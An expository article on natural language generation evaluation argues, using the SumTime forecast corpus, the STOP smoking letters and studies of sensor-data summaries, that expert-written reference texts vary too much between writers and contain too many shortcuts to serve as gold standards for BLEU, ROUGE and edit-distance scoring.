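# Why expert-written reference texts are unreliable gold standards for evaluating natural language generation

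## How generated text is scored against expert writing

Natural language generation (NLG) is the use of computers to produce text in a human language. The input is often non-linguistic data, such as numbers from a weather simulation or readings from a hospital monitor. When the input is structured data of this kind, researchers call the task data-to-text, which Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, describes as summarising and explaining non-linguistic data. To evaluate a program, researchers often compare its output with reference texts, which human experts wrote for the same data. A gold standard is a set of reference texts that researchers treat as the correct answers. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, and his colleague Somayajulu Sripada argued in 2002 that expert texts should not be treated as gold standards.

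### A forecast from a table of numbers

SumTime, a program from Aberdeen, turns simulated weather data into marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), reproduce part of the wind data for 5 October 2000. (Anja Belz was then at the University of Brighton.)

| Time | Wind direction | Average speed (knots) | Gusts (knots) |
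|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | south-southwest (SSW) | 18 | 22 |
| 09:00 | south | 16 | 20 |
| noon | south | 14 | 17 |
| 15:00 | south | 14 | 17 |
| 18:00 | south-southeast (SSE) | 12 | 15 |
| 21:00 | south-southeast | 10 | 12 |
| midnight | variable | 6 | 7 |

A professional forecaster who had these numbers wrote: "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN FALLING VARIABLE 04-08 BY LATE EVENING". ("Backing" means turning anticlockwise.)

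Anyone writing such a line chooses which facts from the input to report (content selection) and which words and sentence forms to use for them (wording). This forecaster reported the wind at 06:00, its turn to the south-southeast and its drop to a light, variable breeze at the end of the day, but left out the southerly wind that fills three rows of the table, the gusts, and the wind's speed after it turned. The forecaster could also have written "decreasing" instead of "falling" and "by midnight" instead of "by late evening".

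The Aberdeen team also extracted the facts the forecaster had selected and gave them to the part of SumTime that handles wording, which produced "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN BECOMING VARIABLE 10 OR LESS BY MIDNIGHT". This line and the forecaster's both fit the last row of the table. The border between selecting facts and wording them is a little blurred, since "10 or less" is both a different phrase from "04-08" and a vaguer claim.

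### Three ways of judging the result

Reiter and Belz sort the evaluation of generated text into three families. One is task-based evaluation, which measures what readers do or decide after reading. To test STOP, a program that produced personalised letters urging people to give up smoking, Reiter's group sent 2,000 smokers either a STOP letter or a control letter and counted how many in each group quit. The trial cost £75,000 and took 20 months to design, run and analyse. More typical studies, of feedback reports on literacy tests and of summaries for neonatal intensive care, cost about £20,000 over six months. They also used up the goodwill of busy professionals, who had to arrange access to the readers.

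Human rating is a cheaper method, in which readers score each text on a fixed scale or say which of two versions they prefer. Lester and Porter brought it into NLG in 1997, when they asked eight domain experts to rate 15 texts each without knowing which ones a person had written. The Aberdeen group ran a preference study of SumTime's forecasts in two months, with no outside grant.

Corpus-based evaluation scores generated texts by their similarity to reference texts, usually with an automatic metric and without human readers. Each run costs almost nothing, needs no domain experts, and gives the same score when repeated on the same files. Developers can therefore check the effect of every day's changes to a system, which they can't do with human studies. These advantages depend on the references already existing, as with the 1,045 professional forecasts that the SumTime team collected together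 with their data. Without such a collection, experts must write the references, which is slow. In BabyTalk, the Aberdeen project on neonatal care, an experienced clinician can need several hours to write one summary from the raw data, and Reiter and Belz estimate that 100 references would take two to three months of a clinician's time.

Ratings and task studies measure a text's effect on readers, whereas comparison with references measures how closely the text resembles what writers produce. The results will agree only to the extent that writers produce what readers need.

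### Scoring by overlap

The metric that made corpus-based evaluation popular came from machine translation. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. They measured closeness by counting matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, the n-gram precision is the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in a reference.

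Raw precision is easy to fool. The nonsense output "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against a reference that contains "the" anywhere. Papineni and colleagues therefore clipped the counts: a word or phrase earns credit no more often than it occurs in any single reference. If the reference has "the" twice, the nonsense output scores 2/7. In full:

pₙ = clipped n-gram matches in all texts ÷ all n-grams in the generated texts

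BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean. Papineni and colleagues preferred it to an ordinary average, which single-word matches would dominate because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows. BP is the brevity penalty, which is needed because a two-word output such as "of the" can have perfect precision. If c is the total length of the generated texts and r is the total length of the references, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

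Counting each item between spaces as one word, SumTime's forecast has 13 words and the forecaster's line, the only reference here, has 12. Eight of SumTime's 13 words match, as do five of its 12 two-word runs, four of its 11 three-word runs and three of its ten four-word runs. SumTime's text is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the BLEU score is 0.41 out of 1. Every missed match involves "becoming", "10 or less" or "midnight", none of which misstates the data. Papineni and colleagues did not intend BLEU for single sentences. They knew that a fluent "East Asian economy" would lose points if every reference had "economy of East Asia", but they expected such accidents to cancel out over a large test set with translators of different styles.

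ROUGE is a family of metrics for document summaries, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), built on the same idea turned round. The basic version, ROUGE-N, measures recall, the share of the reference that the generated text reproduces:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that also occur in the generated text ÷ all n-grams in the reference

For the wind forecast, ROUGE-2 is 5/11, or 0.45. Other ROUGE metrics replace n-grams with the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order (ROUGE-L) or with pairs of words that may have others between them (ROUGE-S). In an example from Lin, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score against the reference "police killed the gunman", even though the second reverses who killed whom.

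Edit distance is older and simpler. It is the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions of words that turns one text into the other. Reiter and Belz charged 1 for an insertion or a deletion and 2 for a substitution, then rescaled the result so that 1 means a perfect match. They do not print the divisor, but the largest distance these costs allow is the combined length of the two texts, m + n, which gives

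score = 1 − (insertions + deletions + 2 × substitutions) ÷ (m + n)

SumTime's line is nine steps from the forecaster's, so it scores 1 − 9/25, or 0.64.

The three metrics part company when there are several references for one input:

- BLEU pools them. An n-gram counts if it occurs in any reference, so a text may take one phrase from one expert and the next from another, and the program computes r from whichever reference is closest in length.
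- ROUGE uses the best match with any single reference. To let human texts be scored on the same footing, Lin's software leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest and averages the results.
- Edit distance, as Reiter and Belz computed it, is the average over all references.

If a program reproduces one of three experts' texts word for word, its BLEU score is 1. Its ROUGE score is somewhat lower, because one of the three scoring rounds leaves out the matching reference. Its edit-distance score may be much lower, because the metric fully penalizes every difference between that expert's text and the other two.

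More references generally raise a BLEU score. On about 500 sentences of news, Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator at 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four, so scores from test sets with different numbers of references are not comparable. Extra references help a particular text only if one of their writers chose the same words. Reiter and Belz had three more meteorologists reword the forecast for 5 October. None of them used SumTime's "becoming", "10 or less" or "midnight", so adding all three texts does not change SumTime's n-gram matches.

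### How the practice reached NLG

This kind of scoring came to the field fairly late. According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), none of the 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on NLG contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Eight years later, in *The Practical Value of N-Grams in Generation*, Langkilde and Knight still argued for a statistical sentence generator by discussing samples of its output.

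The change came with corpus regeneration. In *Evaluation Metrics for Generation* (2000), Bangalore, Rambow and Whittaker took 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, reduced each to an unordered tree of words, had their program turn the tree back into a sentence, and compared the result with the original. One of their metrics, simple string accuracy, is closely related to the edit-distance score. It is one minus the ratio of insertions, deletions and substitutions to the number of words in the original. For "There was no cost estimate for the second phase", their weaker model produced "There was estimate for phase the second no cost", which takes five edits over nine words and scores 0.44. They wanted a quick way to compare versions of their own system, and they explicitly did not claim that the metrics were valid in themselves.

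Two years later, Langkilde-Geary's *An Empirical Verification of Coverage and Correctness for a General-Purpose Sentence Generator* did the same with a section of 2,416 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated collection of newspaper text, and added BLEU. When the input nearly determined the sentence, 57.5% of the generator's outputs matched the original exactly and BLEU was 0.924. With minimal input, exact matches fell to 5.2% and BLEU to 0.514. Part of the drop came from errors, since some of the sentences from minimal input were garbled. But less input also left more acceptable sentences to choose from, and a similarity score does not separate a bad sentence from a good one that differs from the original. Langkilde-Geary granted that exact reproduction was a harsher test than necessary, but defended it by arguing that a generator able to produce any desired sentence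 exactly can meet whatever constraints an application imposes.

That defence works because the original sentence had already settled the content and her fuller inputs settled most of the wording, whereas a table of wind speeds settles neither. Machine translation, where BLEU began, is closer to corpus regeneration in this respect, because the source text fixes what the translator has to convey. Papineni and colleagues nonetheless suggested that BLEU could be adapted to summarisation and similar generation tasks, and NLG researchers soon took up the idea. In *Evaluation in NLG* (2005), Belz and Reiter counted about eight publications since 2002 that evaluated NLG automatically, most often by BLEU or simple string accuracy. By then BLEU was close to official in machine translation. The US standards institute NIST used it as the only measure in its 2005 evaluation, as Belz and Reiter report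 in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2006). By 2010 reviewers expected BLEU in translation papers and ROUGE in summarisation papers. The smaller NLG community still insisted on human evaluation, partly because of evidence that the metrics did not reliably match readers' judgments.

In papers from 2025 and 2026, reference metrics are no longer the standard. Reiter's 2026 review lists four things as typical of current evaluation: large language models as judges of text, detailed annotation of errors by human experts, safety testing, and methods from other disciplines such as medicine. It describes comparison with human references as a traditional technique that no longer works well. Large language models often write as well as people and sometimes better, so a text that differs from the human one isn't necessarily worse. The review is one researcher's reading of the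 field, and Reiter is a long-standing critic of reference metrics. It doesn't count the papers that still report BLEU or ROUGE, so it is evidence of a shift away from these metrics but not of how common they still are.

A score against references is meaningful only under conditions that Papineni and colleagues stated themselves. They asked for good-quality human translations, and they thought one reference per sentence could be enough if the references did not all come from the same translator. A reference has to be correct, so that a text that departs from it is probably worse. It also has to represent what competent people would write, so that a text does not score lower merely for departing from one person's habits. Data-to-text generation requires more than translation did, because experts who look at the same table must also roughly agree on which facts to report.

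## What collections of experts' working texts show

To build SumTime, the Aberdeen group collected more than a thousand professional forecasts and looked for the rules behind them. Some of the rules they found would have made the program write badly. Reiter and Sripada (2002) drew on this experience in *Should Corpora Texts Be Gold Standards for NLG?* to make a general objection to using expert texts as gold standards. Belz and Reiter later listed reasons for such objections, including that a text can be very different from the expert's and still serve its purpose, and that experts' texts are often not good enough to make a realistic test.

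Writer variation and writer error are separate problems. Writer variation means differences in content or wording between texts that competent people write from the same input. Writer error means a choice that serves readers badly, such as leaving something out to save time. In *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) describe the two causes of their bad rules in slightly different terms, as "individual variations between the writers" and choices that suited human writers but not a program. A larger collection of texts will capture more of the variation, but it won't correct an error, and an error that most writers share will look like the norm.

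Most of the evidence comes from attempts to learn rules from expert texts, not from scoring programs against them. But both uses assume that whatever the expert wrote is the right answer for that day's data.

### A corpus of forecasts for oil rigs

Sripada, Reiter and colleagues describe the SumTime-Meteo collection in *Exploiting a parallel TEXT*. From the summer of 2000 the forecasting company WNI Oceanroutes sent the group two sets of files a day, mostly for three oil fields east of Shetland. Each set held the output of three computer weather models and the forecast that a professional had written from it for the company's clients. A forecast runs to about 400 words, with an overview followed by entries on wind, waves, cloud and so on for each of the next few days. The collection stops at 10 May 2002 because after that date the company had a prototype of SumTime installed, and the group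 thought its forecasters might start to write like the program.

Published sizes of the corpus differ. The version the group distributes has 1,119 forecasts, but only 1,045 come with the file of wind and wave data. Other papers use 1,099 forecasts. Below, the first count of "by evening", the digit counts and the figures on omitted time phrases come from the 1,099, and the other analyses of time phrases and verbs come from the 1,119.

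Five forecasters, whom the papers call F1 to F5, wrote the texts, and for most forecasts the group knew which of them was the author. Many popular corpora lack this information, and without it none of the differences described below would have been found. On his blog, Reiter (2017) advised researchers who train systems on a corpus to make an explicit effort to find out where its texts come from. People who write rules by hand usually learn this anyway, because they work alongside the experts.

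### Matching words to numbers

Forecasters rarely give clock times. They write "by evening" or "later", and no standard list defined such phrases. The corpus offered a way to find out what they mean because each phrase corresponds to a set of numbers. Reiter and Sripada's *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases* gives the fullest account of how they linked the phrases to the numbers.

A simple parser split each statement about the wind at 10 metres into phrases and recorded the speed, direction and time expression in each. If a phrase had no speed or direction, the parser carried over the previous one. A row of the data matched a phrase if its speed fell in the stated range and its direction was within 12 degrees of the stated one. Compass points in the data are 22.5 degrees apart, so in practice the direction had to be the same. If several rows matched, the procedure used the one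 whose speed was closest to the middle of the range.

For 25 October 2000 the model predicted a wind of 12 knots from the south-southwest at the start of the day. It predicted ESE 18 at 06:00, ESE 16 at 09:00, E 15 at noon, ENE 15 at 15:00 and NNW 26 at the following midnight, along with some intermediate values. The forecaster's text splits into four phrases:

| Phrase | Rows that match | Result |
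|---|---|---|
| SSW 12-16 | not searched, as there is no time phrase | dropped |
| BACKING ESE 16-20 IN THE MORNING | 06:00 and 09:00 | 06:00, whose speed of 18 is the middle of the range |
| BACKING NE EARLY AFTERNOON | none | dropped |
| THEN NNW 24-28 LATE EVENING | midnight | midnight |

The forecaster may have written the third phrase to correct the model, expecting the wind to turn faster than the model predicted. It may also be a mistake, with NE written for ENE.

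The parser produced 8,198 phrases from the whole corpus. Nearly half had no time phrase, and some further exclusions left 3,654. Of these, 343 matched no row and 772 matched several rows that the speed rule could not separate, which left 2,539 phrases with a time attached. Reiter and Sripada checked the procedure on phrases with an unambiguous meaning, such as "by midnight" or an explicit clock time, and it gave the expected answer in 86% of cases. About one in seven of the attached times may therefore be wrong, so small differences between forecasters in this material mean little.

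### Five meanings of "by evening"

Weather forecasters use "by evening" to mean quite different times. *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (Reiter and Sripada, 2002) reports 149 uses of the phrase. Forecaster F3 most often used it for midnight (35 of 61 uses), whereas F1 and F4 most often used it for 18:00 (19 of 31 and 22 of 29). The differences between forecasters were statistically significant (p < .001).

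That first count relied on a cruder matching procedure, which got 22% of the check cases wrong. The improved procedure, with its error of 14%, found 236 uses. All but nine of them fall at three times:

| Time meant | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 13 |
| 21:00 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Midnight | 2 | 9 | 80 | 5 | 14 |

F3's share of uses at midnight rose from 57% in the first count to 88% in the second. Matching errors should blur differences between writers, since the procedure matches phrases without regard to who wrote them. The gap between F3 and F4 did widen as the errors fell, so it is hard to attribute to noise.

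Distrust of the model doesn't seem to explain F3's usage. If F3 had expected changes to come several hours earlier than the data showed, F3's other time phrases should be off by the same amount. But F3 used "by midday" for noon in 71 of 85 cases, much as the other forecasters did. Reiter and Sripada also checked whether "evening" meant different times in winter and summer, and found no seasonal effect.

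The forecasters agreed on some time phrases more than others. All those who used "by midday" with any frequency meant noon. Everyone who used "by late evening" mainly meant midnight, though F3 did so in 98% of cases and F4 and F5 in about 80%. They disagreed most over names for parts of the day used without "early", "mid" or "late". F4 seems to have treated the morning as 03:00 to 09:00, and F5 as 06:00 to noon.

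Because "by evening" could mean 18:00 in one forecast and midnight in another, people on the rigs, who received forecasts from all five authors, could misread the time of a wind change by six hours. The ambiguity also undermines n-gram scores, which can give full credit for the shared words even when the intended times differ. This problem is easy to overlook because the usual complaint about n-gram scores is that they give no credit when two texts say the same thing in different words.

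Reiter and Sripada thought computers could do better here. A program can always use "by evening" to mean the same time, which human writers find hard, especially when they are in a hurry.

Some colleagues objected that weather forecasting has its own specialised language, and wondered what would happen in a field without one. Reiter and Sripada therefore gave 21 postgraduates and academic staff at Aberdeen descriptions of five people and asked which of them "knows Java", the programming language. Everyone said yes to the person who could write complex programs and no to the one who had only heard of Java, but 13 of the 21 said yes to someone who could write programs of a single class but not larger ones. Reiter and Sripada also cite older work in which ordinary speakers differed over plain words. Fieldworkers for the *Dictionary of American Regional English* asked people what they say when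 the wind begins to increase, and collected 228 different answers. The Java questionnaire was small, and neither study concerns experts writing reports, but they make it unlikely that the forecasters' disagreement was peculiar to one office.

### Habits of wording

Besides giving the same words different meanings, the forecasters used different words for the same thing. For a change at midnight, F1 and F2 most often wrote "later", F3 "by late evening", F4 "by midnight" and F5 "in evening". Only one of the five used "freshening" for a moderate rise in wind speed. Some wrote "N" for a northerly wind and others "N'LY".

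The counts of single-digit wind speeds, which Reiter, Sripada and Robertson report, show what happens when these habits are pooled:

| Forecaster | Wrote "5" | Wrote "05" | Wrote "6" | Wrote "06" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 7 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 364 |
| F4 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 154 |
| F5 | 122 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Not known | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 133 | 49 | 135 | 531 |

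A program that followed the totals would write wind speeds as "5" but "06", a mixture that no forecaster used. F3 and F4 always included the zero, and the others never did. The mixture arises because the forecasters also differed in which speeds they mentioned. F3 always gave a figure for light winds and strongly preferred even numbers, so F3 dominates the count for six. F5 was the only forecaster who gave figures for light winds without this preference, so F5 dominates the count for five. F1 avoided the choice by writing "10 OR LESS".

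These habits make the forecast for 5 October 2000 in the previous section look less like a neutral standard. It ends "FALLING VARIABLE 04-08 BY LATE EVENING". F2 always wrote "easing" before "variable", F4 always wrote "decreasing", F5 never used "variable", and F1 did not give figures for light winds. That leaves F3, whose favourite phrase for midnight was "by late evening". SumTime lost points on this text for "becoming", "10 or less" and "midnight", yet "10 or less" was F1's regular phrase and "by midnight" was F4's. The same computer text might well have scored better if a different forecaster had been on duty that day.

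Verb choice was just as personal. To predict whether a forecaster would describe a drop in the wind as "decreasing", "easing" or "falling", Reiter and Sripada used a program that learns if-then rules from features of the data, such as the size of the drop, together with the author and the date. The learned rules were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common verb, "easing". Forecasters F1 and F2 never used "decreasing", while F3 kept it for large drops over a long interval. The rules for F4 and F5 included a calendar date, which suggests that they changed their habits during the project. Sripada and colleagues report that the program could find useful rules for individuals, but found none for the corpus as a whole without the author's identity.

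So each forecaster followed fairly regular rules, and the corpus looks erratic only because it mixes five sets of rules. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues likewise describe major differences between individuals, both in which near-synonyms they preferred and in what they meant by particular words.

### Omissions made to save time

The clearest evidence that forecasters sometimes wrote badly concerns winds that change steadily all day. If a southerly wind rose from 10 to 20 knots over the forecast period, a forecaster might write "S 8-12 RISING TO 18-22" and leave out "BY MIDNIGHT". Forecasters most often omitted the time phrase in such cases (33%), and the next most common choice was "later" (14%). The group programmed SumTime to omit the phrase too, but experts who were shown its forecasts said this was incorrect. Readers find a forecast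 more useful if it gives the time, because they then don't have to remember when the forecast period ends.

The forecasters omitted the time phrase in 33% of cases. This was the most common single choice because the other two-thirds, which did include a time phrase, were split among many wordings. Most of the corpus is therefore consistent with the experts' advice, and a program that first learned whether to give a time, and only then how to word it, would have reached the better rule. But when evaluators use the forecasts as references, a program that follows the experts' advice will still lose points for surplus words against about a third of them.

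Reiter and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasters left the phrase out, but conversations with the forecast managers suggested haste. The computer models are updated constantly and clients want a forecast based on the latest run, so forecasters benefit from starting late and writing quickly. If the newer data improves the forecast more than the missing words harm it, the forecaster is right to leave them out. A program has no such reason, because omitting two words saves it no appreciable time. On this argument, a text that is a good solution for a forecaster under time pressure can be a poor model for a writer without a deadline.

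The managers also discussed a mistake that forecasters sometimes made by describing the wind's speed and direction as changing together when the model predicted that they would change at different times. A program would have to misreport its data to match the reference in these cases.

In the corpus, "later" occurs 837 times, "by late evening" 327 times and "by midnight" 184 times. Belz and Reiter note that forecast readers dislike "later" as a way of saying midnight, because it means something else in another type of forecast. SumTime's developers deliberately chose "by midnight", although it is the least common of the three.

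The evidence for writer error is weaker than the evidence for variation. It consists of experts' comments and managers' explanations. There is no count of how many experts objected and, in these analyses, no test of whether a missing phrase ever misled a reader. Experts' opinions also weren't always a better guide than the texts. At the start of the project, a meteorologist gave the group a spreadsheet for deciding which changes in wind speed to report. The threshold was 5 knots for winds ending between 15 and 40 knots, and 10 knots for lighter or stronger winds, because moderate changes matter little to a supply boat in a light wind, and in a very strong wind the boat won't try to unload at all.

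The forecasts in the corpus better fitted a different method, which draws straight lines through the data and reports the points where the slope changes. Sripada and colleagues illustrate this with an invented day on which the wind rises evenly from 5 to 13 knots. The line method reports the start and end of the rise, so the text ends "by midnight". A threshold of 5 knots stops at the first value that is 5 knots higher, so the text ends "by mid afternoon", although the wind keeps rising for another nine hours. The line method did better when the two were compared, and the meteorologist came to accept it. He had used the spreadsheet partly because it was easy for a non-programmer to understand.

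Working texts can contain knowledge that experts can't easily put into words, as well as shortcuts that they would not defend. SumTime's developers had to weigh both the corpus and the experts' suggestions when they chose a phrase for each of eight times of day. They kept the most common corpus phrase for three of the times and did not adopt the experts' exact wording for any. For 09:00, they replaced the most common corpus phrase, "by midday", with "by morning".

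### Three conditions and some repairs

From this experience Reiter and colleagues drew up three conditions under which a collection of texts is a good source of rules:

- Coverage: it is large and includes unusual and borderline cases as well as normal ones.
- Correctness: its texts are what the developers would like the program to produce.
- Consistency: apart from some noise, the same input generally leads to the same output.

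They thought that data for medical diagnosis or speech recognition probably meet all three. SumTime-Meteo met only the first. The STOP project on smoking met none, since doctors don't normally write personalised letters to smokers and the group had only 30 letters, which experts had written for the project.

The conditions were meant for texts used for learning, but correctness and consistency matter just as much when the texts serve as references. Coverage matters somewhat differently, because a test set with few unusual days can still give a fair score for ordinary ones.

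There are several ways to reduce inconsistency, and each has drawbacks. The simplest is to keep only one author's texts. That shrinks the corpus considerably and doesn't guarantee consistency, because people change. In the STOP project, the group asked one expert to respond again to two questionnaires he had answered 15 months earlier. He wrote somewhat different letters, and smokers preferred the new ones. The group also found that different experts were better at different kinds of information, so using a single author loses what the others know.

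A second repair gives the learning program each text's author as an input, so that it can learn separate rules for F3 and F4. Reiter and Sripada recommended this for studies of other corpora too. They pointed to rules that other researchers had learned for when English writers omit a verb phrase, and wondered how much of the remaining error came from differences between individuals. The method requires knowing who wrote each text, and it leaves open which author the program should imitate. For wind verbs, it removed only about a quarter of the error.

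Reiter and colleagues favoured a third course, which is to find the choices that differ between writers but that each writer makes consistently, and let the system's user set them. SumTime handles the leading zero this way. This approach requires analysing each writer separately, which most published corpus studies had not done. It also doesn't fully solve the scoring problem, because a reference text reflects only one setting, and a program that correctly followed a user's different choice would be marked down.

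Developers already had cruder ways of dealing with variation. Belz, in *Automatic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts Using Comprehensive Probabilistic Generation-Space Models*, observes that people who write rules by hand often have to eliminate much of the variation in their corpus to keep the work manageable. She cites PLANDOC, a 1990s project that found a "tremendous variety" of possible sentences for each type of message and settled for a restricted language. This is a sensible way to build a system, but it ensures that the output will differ from many of the texts in the corpus.

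Incorrect texts have no comparable repair. Even a sophisticated analysis of a corpus recovers the rules its writers followed, so if those rules suit a writer in a hurry, the recovered rules will too. Reiter and colleagues allow that some aspects of the texts, such as word choice, may be unaffected by time pressure, and that general grammar can come from a general corpus. Otherwise they recommend checking corpus-derived rules with experts, and experts' rules against a corpus. They warn against testing corpus-derived rules on more of the same corpus, even on held-back texts. Scoring a program against held-back forecasts is a test of this kind.

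They add that a corpus contains no record of how sure its writers were. Experts in both projects varied less when revising a program's drafts than when writing from scratch, probably because they concentrated on the points they felt confident about. In a finished forecast, a choice the writer would have defended looks the same as one the writer had no strong preference about.

### One author to a forecast

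Each forecast in SumTime-Meteo had a single author, so the analyses compare what F3 wrote on some days with what F4 wrote on others. Reiter (2021), in *NLG drives consistent narratives*, recalls that the forecasters worked on a rota, so there is no obvious reason why one of them would have had systematically different weather to describe. The comparison of habits is therefore reasonably fair, but it does not show how much any two forecasters would have differed on the same morning given the same data.

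The lack of a second text for each forecast matters most for content selection. Combining each forecaster's uses of "by evening" reveals differences in what they mean by it. But when a forecaster leaves out a change in the wind, there is no colleague's text to show whether someone else would have reported it. The closest substitute is a comparison with the SumTime program. Sripada and colleagues reduced the program's forecasts and the forecasters' to lists of times, speeds and directions, and found a good match in about 85% of cases, which came from days of routine weather. Most of the remaining 15% came from days with more complex conditions, when they believe the forecasters were working from an overview of the weather and not just from the table of numbers. The comparison suggests that content is fairly predictable on easy days, but it is not evidence that the forecasters would make the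 same choices as one another.

The analyses also covered only five writers, all working for one company and one kind of client, so they show that competent writers can differ this much but not how much they typically do. Measuring typical variation requires several experts to write from the same input, as two gas turbine experts did on a small scale for the same Aberdeen project.

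## What happens when several experts write from the same input

The Aberdeen group needed a vocabulary for patterns in gas turbine sensor data, so they asked two experts to describe the same 38 signal fragments, each a stretch of readings from a single sensor. Although the descriptions averaged only 8.3 words, Reiter and Sripada report that the two experts never wrote the same description. The differences came from the writers, since both experts looked at the same data, unlike the forecasters in the weather corpus, who had written about different days.

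Many of the differences were only in wording. One expert typically wrote "rise" where the other wrote "increase". Only expert A used "bathtub" and "dome", and only expert B used "square wave" and "transient". Other differences were in content. For one short fragment of signal, A wrote "Generally steady with a slow rising trend" and then mentioned a lot of noise and a few small steps. B wrote "Rising trend, with noise", which omits the steps and A's judgment that the signal was mostly steady.

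The difference over "oscillation" is harder to classify. Both experts used the word for six of the signals, and B alone used it for two more. Reiter and Sripada suggest that the experts agreed on signals that closely resembled a sine wave and sometimes disagreed on less regular ones, but say they have too few examples to be sure. If A's descriptions served as references, a program that followed B's usage would lose points on those two signals, and the loss would look the same as one for writing "rise" instead of "increase".

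Respondents to the "knows Java" questionnaire also all read the same descriptions, and they disagreed about more than the person limited to programs of a single class. Five of the 21 accepted someone as knowing Java who could produce only very simple programs with the help of a tool, and three accepted someone who could only make small changes to an existing program. Reiter and Sripada had to drop a sixth description, of a person who could "create complex Java libraries", because a few respondents weren't sure whether this meant programming or just bundling files together. They also cite an experiment by Malt and colleagues in which 76 native English speakers named 60 real-world objects and all agreed on the name of only two. Because these respondents were labelling things rather than writing reports, the results are evidence about word meaning but not about what a writer would choose to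 say.

### Letters to the same smokers

Experts had much more room to vary the content in the STOP project. An expert received a smoker's completed four-page questionnaire, wrote that person a letter, and explained the reasoning aloud into a tape recorder. The project held 30 such sessions on 24 questionnaires, six of which went to two experts each. *Knowledge Acquisition for Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, Robertson and Osman) lists the main participants as two general practitioners, a consultant in chest medicine, a nurse, and a psychologist who specialised in health leaflets. The doctors and the nurse were used to talking to smokers, and the psychologist to writing leaflets that were the same for everyone, so they were experts in the subject but not in writing personalised letters.

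Some experts included practical advice on how to quit in letters to smokers who did not currently intend to, and others left it out. The team programmed STOP to leave it out, partly because of the Stages of Change model, a psychological theory under which such advice is inappropriate for people who aren't yet planning to stop. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that smokers' comments during the clinical trial later suggested this was a mistake. They don't say how many experts included the advice. Only six of the questionnaires went to two experts, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the smokers and not between the experts.

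The experts could also agree and still miss something readers wanted. None of their letters went into the medical details of smoking, and a few smokers said they would have liked more of this. The team adopted a positive, unthreatening tone based on the sessions, but some smokers said a more "brutal" approach would work better on them. Reiter and colleagues suggest that such letters might not have suited the small number of people the experts considered. If the experts' letters served as references, a program that added medical detail for the smokers who wanted it would lose points against every letter.

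Part of the variation arose before anyone started writing. In a separate exercise, three doctors each sorted questionnaires into groups of similar smokers, and they did not fully agree on the groups. They accepted the team's compromise, which grouped smokers by how much they wanted to quit. STOP then used these groups to decide which sections a letter would have. Someone who wanted to quit but lacked confidence got encouragement and help with obstacles such as weight gain, while a committed smoker got a short, gentle reminder of the drawbacks. Two doctors who put the same person in different groups would probably write quite different letters.

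Experts also used knowledge that was not in the questionnaire's answers. One doctor guessed from a smoker's address that he lived several floors up, and worried that the smoker would be unable to leave home if he became more breathless. A colleague who didn't know the area could not have made this point from the form alone.

One doctor wrote to the same two smokers again after 15 months, which tests how consistent a single writer is. Reiter and colleagues print a paragraph from each session. In 1997 he told the smoker to consider nicotine patches, which double the chances of success for people who smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day. In 1999 he gave the same advice but first explained why: the smoker lit the first cigarette within 30 minutes of waking, which suggested a moderate addiction and therefore possible withdrawal symptoms. Both paragraphs ended by recommending a pharmacist or GP for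 more information, but in the second he used more facts from the same questionnaire. Reiter and colleagues think the experts were still learning how to write such letters. That is plausible for a new kind of text, so the change may overstate how much an experienced forecaster would vary from year to year.

The team also tried to resolve disagreements by having experts discuss or write a leaflet together. This worked better with two people than with larger groups. Anyone who later uses a jointly written text as a reference cannot see the disagreement behind it.

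### Choosing events from sensor data

For data-to-text, the most relevant question is whether two experts report the same events from the same readings. The Aberdeen studies of sensor data describe how individual experts choose which events to report. These descriptions give reasons to expect disagreement but do not measure it.

In *A Two-stage Model for Content Determination*, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues recorded a meteorologist thinking aloud as he wrote forecasts. He first built a mental picture of the weather, or "overview", and only then decided what to tell the client. If the weather simulation predicted a northerly wind all day except for one north-easterly value, he used the overview to judge whether that value was real weather worth reporting or a simulation error. Another time, the simulation predicted a wind of 19 knots and he wrote "20-24". He knew that oil-rig staff switch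 to different procedures above 20 knots and that the actual wind would often pass that limit, so he wanted to give them a clear signal. Another forecaster could reasonably have reported 19 knots.

The forecaster thought that most data sets did not need an overview, although using one could improve a forecast. This fits the earlier finding that SumTime's content matched the forecasters' in routine weather but diverged on complex days. Turbine experts, who had no tradition of writing summaries and mostly commented orally, worked similarly. They looked for abnormal readings but had to interpret each sensor in light of the others, since a rise in output voltage is unremarkable if the fuel input has risen too.

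Doctors in intensive care add interpretation to the readings they summarize. *Summarizing Neonatal Time Series Data* (Sripada, Reiter and colleagues) includes one doctor's summary of a three-hour trace of a premature or sick baby's blood pressure. He described a stable reading of about 30, noted a brief disturbance from blood sampling, and called the pressure inadequate. When it fell further and then began to climb, he wrote that he suspected someone had started dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure. He inferred this from the shape of the curve, and another doctor might have inferred something else or left the inference out.

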